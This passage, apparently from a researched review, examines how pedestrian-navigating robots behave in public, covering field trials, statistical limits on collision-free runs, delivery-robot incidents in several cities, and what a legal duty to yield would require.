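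The robot touched a pedestrian, or something a pedestrian was pulling, in 7 of the 110 trials. In five of these, the operator or the second supervisor pressed the emergency stop, so the robot did not use the sliding manoeuvre. The other two contacts, both with a shopping trolley, were so light that the robot's controller did not respond and the trolley's owner did not notice. The team attributes the contacts to the robot's limited acceleration, its inability to move sideways, and failures to detect people standing close to something else.

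The robot also drove into shops and into the middle of queues. A robot can do either without hitting anyone or even passing close to them, so a measure based on distance may not register that it has cut into a queue and taken somebody's place.

In trials where the rider chose the direction and the controller helped to avoid people, the closest pedestrian was 1.44 metres away on average in sparse crowds and 0.85 metres in dense ones. Riders kept an average closest distance of 1.20 metres from people, compared with 1.08 metres for the controller by itself in similar crowds.

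The Munich robot's controller, SICNav, plans the robot's path and predicts how people will react to it in a single calculation, on the assumption that they follow ORCA. To keep the calculation fast enough, it does this only for the two people who would collide with the robot soonest, and treats everybody else as a fixed obstacle. This approach resembles Trautman's joint prediction and carries the same risk that people may cooperate less than predicted.

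An operator had to take over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements, although pavements made up less than a third of the distance. Samavi and colleagues think this was mainly because the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb.

| Area | Distance | Takeovers | Takeovers per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
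| Main campus | 3.75 km | 20 | 5.3 |
| Pavements | 2.02 km | 27 | 13.4 |
| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2 | 2.1 |

The takeover rate measures the performance of the whole system, including perception, so it is a poor guide to how the robot treated pedestrians. A useful count would separate takeovers made to protect a person from those made because of kerbs, software faults or the robot losing track of its position. Samavi and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and plan to compare SICNav with other controllers, including by number of takeovers.

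### Robots that keep learning in public

All the learned policies in these trials had finished training before the robots encountered the public. Other systems keep learning from real encounters, which avoids the need to simulate pedestrians accurately. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) describes several. SELFI starts from an existing policy that navigates by camera and learns a correction to its estimates of how good each action is. DR-MPC learns corrections to the movements that a conventional planner proposes.

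The paper's method is meant to preserve what the robot can already do. The base policy is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement, with different noise giving different plausible movements. Further training leaves this network unchanged and teaches the robot only which noise to feed it, so the robot chooses among movements that the base policy could already have made.

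Many people step aside for a robot, so one that learns in public is learning in a version of the visible setting. If its reward favours speed, it could become more assertive each day it is deployed, especially if people also make way for a supervisor. Unless the robot loses reward for every intervention, a supervisor who steps in before each collision would add to this effect, because the robot would never experience the result of pushing ahead. These predictions come from the earlier simulations, and a trial could test them by recording who gives way in its first and last weeks.

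### What a run without collisions can establish

A robot that has not hit anyone may be very safe, or may not have driven for long enough. If the chance of a collision in each encounter is *p*, and encounters are independent, the probability of no collision in *n* encounters is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the collision rate per encounter is *p*, the probability of seeing no collisions in *n* encounters falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* encounters without a collision, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

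At MIT, ten journeys of 50 metres at 1.2 metres per second take about seven minutes in total. With 10.2 people a minute coming within 2 metres, the vehicle met about 71 people. The upper bound on its chance of hitting each person is then 3/71, or 4.2%. A rate as high as one person in 24 is implausible, but the trial alone cannot exclude it.

To lower the bound to one collision in 10,000 encounters, the vehicle would have needed 30,000 encounters without a collision, or 49 hours of driving at the same rate of traffic. Even at that bound, a robot that met 500 people a day could hit someone every 20 days. Research groups seldom have the staff to supervise a robot for 49 hours, which is one reason to look at commercial fleets.

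The same calculation for the museum's 20 crossings gives an upper bound of about 15% on the collision rate per crossing, which is above the 12% rate that the same system had among recorded pedestrians. If the robot had a 12% chance of a collision in each museum crossing, it would still have had about an 8% chance of completing all 20 without one. The trial is therefore only modest evidence that the robot did better among real people than among recordings. The two tests also defined a collision differently.

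The lack of recorded contacts in the museum and MIT trials also does not show that learned policies are safer than Qolo's controllers. At Qolo's contact rate of 7 in 110, the chance of no contact would have been 27% for the 20 museum crossings and 52% for the ten runs at MIT. Paez-Granados and colleagues ran more trials and recorded even contacts that the pedestrian did not notice, so they were more likely to report contacts.

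The bound is also optimistic, because encounters are not independent. Everyone who met the vehicle at MIT was in the same building, in similar light, so a fault that appears only in strong sunlight or among small children might never have shown up. A thousand encounters in one hallway are weaker evidence than a thousand spread over ten places. If a team makes many runs and publishes only the best one, the formula does not apply.

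### Has anyone compared an assertive robot with a deferential one?

None of these trials tested both an assertive and a deferential version of a learned policy in the same place. Xie and Dames had a suitable pair in their simulations, where they compared their own policy with an earlier learned policy that often stopped and waited for obstacles to clear. In a simulated lobby with 35 people, the earlier policy took an average of 17.8 seconds to reach a goal and theirs took 11.4, but they ran only their own policy on the campus.

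The nearest thing to such a comparison is from Lausanne, where researchers tested two controllers on the same street in crowds of similar density. One avoided people mainly by steering and the other mainly by slowing down.

| | Mainly steering | Mainly slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 16 | 20 |
| Trials with a contact | 2 | 2 |
| Average closest distance to a pedestrian | 1.19 m | 1.08 m |
| Speed of the journey relative to an empty street | 28% | 32% |

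Paez-Granados and colleagues expected more contacts with the steering controller, but recorded too few to draw a conclusion. If the true contact rates were the observed 12.5% and 10%, it would take about 2,500 trials with each controller to detect the difference reliably. The difference in distance is clearer, but the team attributes it to the steering controller's larger safety outline rather than to how it avoids people. They also conclude that the robot reached its goal faster with the steering controller, but their averages show the slowing controller was slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

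Both controllers try to avoid people, so the trial compares two ways of yielding. The Caltech cafeteria runs come closer to comparing assertive with deferential behaviour, because some of the planners modelled people as cooperating with the robot and others did not. However, none of those planners was trained by reinforcement learning.

Hirose and colleagues compared learned policies on a real robot, running five experiments in each of three places. Their policy, trained to disturb people less, reduced collisions with pedestrians by more than 80% and intrusions into personal space by more than 30% compared with the alternatives, which included the same method trained on recordings with fewer encounters. It also made room for people in narrow corridors. However, the team had asked the pedestrians to walk around the robot so that every policy would face similar situations. Because the pedestrians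 were following instructions, the results cannot show whether passers-by would have given way more to one policy than to another.

A proper comparison of assertive and deferential robots would need far fewer encounters than a proof of safety. If people give way in 60% of conflicts with an assertive robot and 30% of conflicts with a deferential one, a study with about 42 conflicts for each robot would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in five of the people who came near the MIT vehicle was on a conflicting path, it would have had 42 conflicts in about 21 minutes. Yao and colleagues already have policies trained with different cost limits, which would suit such a comparison. The main extra work would be to film the encounters from above and have someone who does not know which policy was running judge who gave way.

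## Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery fleets meet far more pedestrians than research trials do. Coco, which delivers restaurant food in several US cities, claims more than one million miles of deliveries, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. The robots' top speed is about 5 miles per hour, so that distance would take at least 200,000 hours to drive. If each robot passed one person a minute, the fleet would have had 12 million encounters, compared with about 71 in the campus trial at MIT.

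These encounters, including collisions and blocked pavements, reveal little about reinforcement learning because it is unclear whether any of the fleets uses it. Starship, which operates on many campuses and in several countries, says it uses its own mapping, navigation and obstacle-avoidance technology and has a remote assistant monitor the robots. Some accounts of Starship also mention machine learning, but a robot can use machine learning to recognise people and still follow hand-written rules about when to stop. The studies and news reports below do not establish how Coco, Serve, Kiwibot or Avride produced their driving policies.

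### Who adjusts on the pavement

The largest count of encounters comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship had introduced 30 robots. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, filmed ten places on the campus over five days and reviewed 187 hours of video. They counted an encounter when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other, and left out people who had approached a robot on purpose. Of the 201 encounters, 169 were with pedestrians.

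| What the pedestrian did | Robot reached the spot first | Pedestrian reached the spot first | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 51 | 54 | 105 |
| Stopped or slowed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sped up | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| Total | 95 | 74 | 169 |

Two thirds of the pedestrians acted to avoid the robot, nearly all of them by swerving. Swerving was even more common among those who went ahead of the robot.

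The robots also adjusted, although Gehrke and colleagues do not list their manoeuvres separately. The study's totals imply that the robots stopped completely in about a third of all encounters and seldom swerved. When the pedestrian arrived first, the robot stopped about half of the time. These estimates are less certain than the figures for pedestrians because they are hard to reconcile with the team's remark that, in the closer conflicts, robots that arrived first were more likely to swerve than to do nothing.

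In 12 encounters there was no gap in time between the robot and the pedestrian, so either they touched or part of the person's body was directly above the knee-high robot. In the 28 closest conflicts where the robot arrived first, half of the pedestrians did nothing. They may not have noticed the robot, or may have seen that it was already getting out of their way.

*Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025) reports a smaller count from West Hollywood, with similar results. Of the 25 pedestrians observed meeting Serve's robots, 11 veered, 5 stopped or slowed, and 9 did neither. Most of the detours were small, but two people moved more than 3 metres aside. The paper also states that 64% carried on without significant adjustment, but in these counts 64% is the share who did adjust, so the statement may be a mistake. Marohn does not report how often the robots gave way, so we cannot tell whether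 pedestrians or robots adjusted more.

Counts like these miss the smaller ways people make room. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton and studied about 12 hours of video moment by moment. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited to put down a traffic cone until the robot had passed. A window cleaner stopped work to make room, then told the slow-moving robot to hurry up and gave it a small kick. Pelikan and colleagues describe people as granting the robots passage, and caution that making room for a robot does not mean accepting it.

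Robots can also delay people who never cross their path. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University watched Kiwibot's robots for 25 hours during a 2021 pilot in Pittsburgh. A woman stepped into the street to keep her barking dogs away from a robot, a cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. The researchers saw no collisions or near-collisions, which they attributed to the quiet routes and to the robots stopping and waiting when people came close. But robots that stopped attracted children, and in one case a mother and four children stood around one for over a minute, blocking the pavement.

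Some passers-by helped robots that were stuck. One woman lifted a robot out of a gap beside the pavement, and a construction worker raised a vacuum hose so another could drive underneath. Other passers-by took a photograph and walked on. The study doesn't report what share of passers-by helped. It is an open question whether a delivery company should depend on strangers' unpaid work.

### Robots that pressed on

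Chicago has had some of the most heated disputes over delivery robots. Its pilot programme licensed Coco in November 2024, and Serve joined in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The programme will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

In 2026 two delivery robots smashed bus shelters in the city within a week. The first, operated by Serve, drove through a glass side panel in West Town. Two days later a Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that nobody was hurt in the first crash and that Serve promised to investigate and pay for the repair. Coco called its crash rare and isolated, and told The Spokesman-Review that none of its robots had hit such a structure before.

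Both robots kept going when they should have stopped, but neither was assertive in the sense of making a pedestrian give way. A robot that drives into a glass panel has probably failed to detect it, and making the robot yield more readily would not fix that. The same fault could be dangerous if the robot also failed to detect people.

The complaints about pedestrians having to move describe behaviour closer to assertiveness. The organiser of a Chicago petition told CBS News that a robot came towards his family with its headlights on and that they instinctively got out of its way. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, he also says that people often have to step into the street and that he has seen a report of somebody struck by a robot's safety flag. The flag case is second-hand, and the article does not identify the company whose robot was involved.

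The family moved before the robot had to stop, so their experience does not show that it would have held its course. Walkers in the gymnasium experiments similarly gave up a lead they could have kept. Even so, the family had to leave the path, and a robot that stops only at the last moment will often make people do this.

Starship says that its robots are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change. WSOC-TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that in Santa Monica, where Coco deploys 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the programme occasionally hears from someone whom a robot has treated "brusquely", but he calls such complaints infrequent. Few people who take one step aside would probably call the city about it, so a low number of complaints is better evidence that serious trouble is rare than that people seldom have to move.

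### Robots that stopped in the way

On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a group of Coco robots crowding a pavement. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company apologised and blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at once as they left their station. If this explanation is right, the fault lay in how the company dispatched its fleet, and the robots would have filled the pavement even if each had been entirely deferential.

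A councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline that he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots obstructing the pavement. A transport consultant saw two robots block each other outside a Miami restaurant until one backed away, a deadlock that would have continued if both had only waited.

In an older complaint, the most serious of this kind, a student in a wheelchair said that one of Starship's robots had trapped her in a kerb ramp, the slope from the road up to the pavement. The University of Pittsburgh then paused a test of the robots. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the robots apparently waited in these ramps before crossing the road. A wheelchair user could not go over the kerb beside the ramp, as someone on foot could have.

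Some people block a robot deliberately. Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*, citing a local broadcaster, reports that police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired teacher, for standing in front of an Avride robot. She was protesting against robots taking delivery workers' jobs and, like the children in the Japanese shopping mall, was not trying to get past.

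Local authorities have responded in different ways. Toronto has banned robots from its pavements since 2021. In one Chicago ward, about 500 people answered a survey on whether Coco and Serve should expand there, and nearly 83% strongly disagreed, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. People who were annoyed may have been more likely to respond, so the figure may not reflect opinion across the ward. The alderman refused the expansion but let Coco keep the area it already served. Elsewhere in the city, Serve now covers three more neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

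### What a duty to yield would require

Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians. They must weigh less than 550 pounds (249 kilograms) without cargo and may use pavements, road shoulders and cycle lanes, according to the City of Pittsburgh's *Autonomous Technology* page. An operator needs authorisation from the state's transport department. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* gives the speed limit as 12 miles per hour.

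These limits are far above what the delivery robots described here need. A Starship robot weighs about 80 pounds empty and travels at about 4 miles per hour. A robot at both legal limits would have roughly 60 times as much kinetic energy. If both braked at 2 metres per second squared, the Starship robot would stop in 0.8 metres and the other in 7.2 metres. A small, slow robot can therefore yield by stopping much more easily, regardless of who has legal priority.

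Two pedestrians who meet have no fixed order, so calling a robot a pedestrian does not settle whether it or a person should go first. A legislature could settle this by requiring robots to yield to people, but in 2022 Gehrke and colleagues noted that few city or state codes regulated how these robots operate, including whether they must yield.

A robot could easily meet such a duty at a plain crossing. Starship says its robots slow down when something is beside them and stop completely when something is in front. If the robot in the corridor did this early enough, the woman could walk on. A wheelchair user who met a Kiwibot robot at a road crossing in Pittsburgh rated it 5 out of 5 for safety because it stopped and would not move again until she had.

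On the kerb ramp, however, the robot blocked the student by stopping. The student needed the space it was standing in, so the robot could have yielded only by backing out or by waiting somewhere else. Where a robot stops also matters on a narrow pavement. Kiwibot's robot is about 45 centimetres wide. Stopping in the middle of a pavement 1.2 metres wide would leave less than 40 centimetres on either side, whereas pulling over to the edge first would leave about 75 centimetres, just enough for a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide.

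A duty to yield would therefore have to cover where the robot stops as well as when. It could require a minimum clear width beside any stationary robot and forbid waiting in kerb ramps. An inspector could check both without judging who should have gone first. Operators could meet much of this duty by choosing better routes and waiting places, without a new driving policy. Pulling over is not a complete solution, though, because the robot that yielded early in Tan and colleagues' simulations delayed people more than one that shared the task of avoiding collisions.

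A robot that yields by braking can also trip people, a risk that Paez-Granados and colleagues warned about. In one video by Pelikan and colleagues, a robot drove over some floor markings and stopped abruptly with nothing visible in its way, and a pedestrian following it almost tripped. A law that considered only people in front of the robot would encourage operators to make it brake at the slightest doubt, which could make such accidents more common.

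If a robot must always yield and can do so only by stopping, anyone can hold it up for as long as they like. The police who arrested Marvin charged her with disturbing public order, which does not by itself mean that the robot had the right of way. A legislature that gave pedestrians priority would still have to decide whether deliberately blocking a robot is an offence.

### Who supplies the figures

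To compare fleets, a city would need to know how many people the robots met, how many had to move and how many were hurt. Most published figures are operators' totals of distance or deliveries.

| Fleet | Exposure | Harm or conflict reported | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship, worldwide | Over 6 million miles and 4 million deliveries, in totals now some years old | No injury count given with the totals | Company |
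| Coco | Over 1 million miles | First collision with "a structure like this" | Company |
| Serve | Hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 | No "serious incident" | Company |
| Kiwibot, Pittsburgh pilot | 9 real and 1,400 simulated deliveries | 17 incidents, including a collision with a seated café customer | Residents' and operators' reports, relayed by university researchers |
| Starship, Northern Arizona campus | 187 hours of video at ten places | 201 close encounters, 12 with no gap in time | University researchers |

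Serve's claim depends on what counts as a serious incident, which its statement to CBS News does not define. If the company had made 200,000 deliveries without a serious incident, the rate of such incidents would probably be below one in 67,000 deliveries. This holds only if Serve learned of every incident, but someone who twists an ankle jumping aside may never report it.

The Pittsburgh pilot reported both its trips and its incidents, but it was small. *Sharing the Sidewalk* lists only 15 of the 17 incidents, and in 13 of those, people kicked, threw, flipped or vandalised a robot. One person was hit in 1,409 trips, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 250 trips to one in 56,000. The robots also drove mostly on quiet or wide pavements, and never in heavy rain or snow, so even a precise rate would not apply to a busy shopping street.

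About 16 robots an hour passed each camera in the Arizona videos, or some 3,000 in all, with roughly one close encounter for every 15 robots. At that rate, a fleet whose robots passed such places 1,000 times a day would have about 67 close encounters, and pedestrians would swerve in about 35 of them. The real number depends on how crowded the place is. Two of the busiest places on the campus had wide paths and few crossings, and one of them had no close encounters.

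Cities are still working out what data to require. Robot companies have been more willing to share data than self-driving car companies, according to WSOC-TV, and Coco shares the location of obstacles with a navigation app for blind people. That helps pedestrians avoid badly parked scooters, but it does not show how often pedestrians have to avoid Coco's robots. The robots carry cameras, so operators could count the people who swerve or stop near them. Cities would need to check a sample of the footage themselves, because otherwise the operators would decide what counts as having to move.
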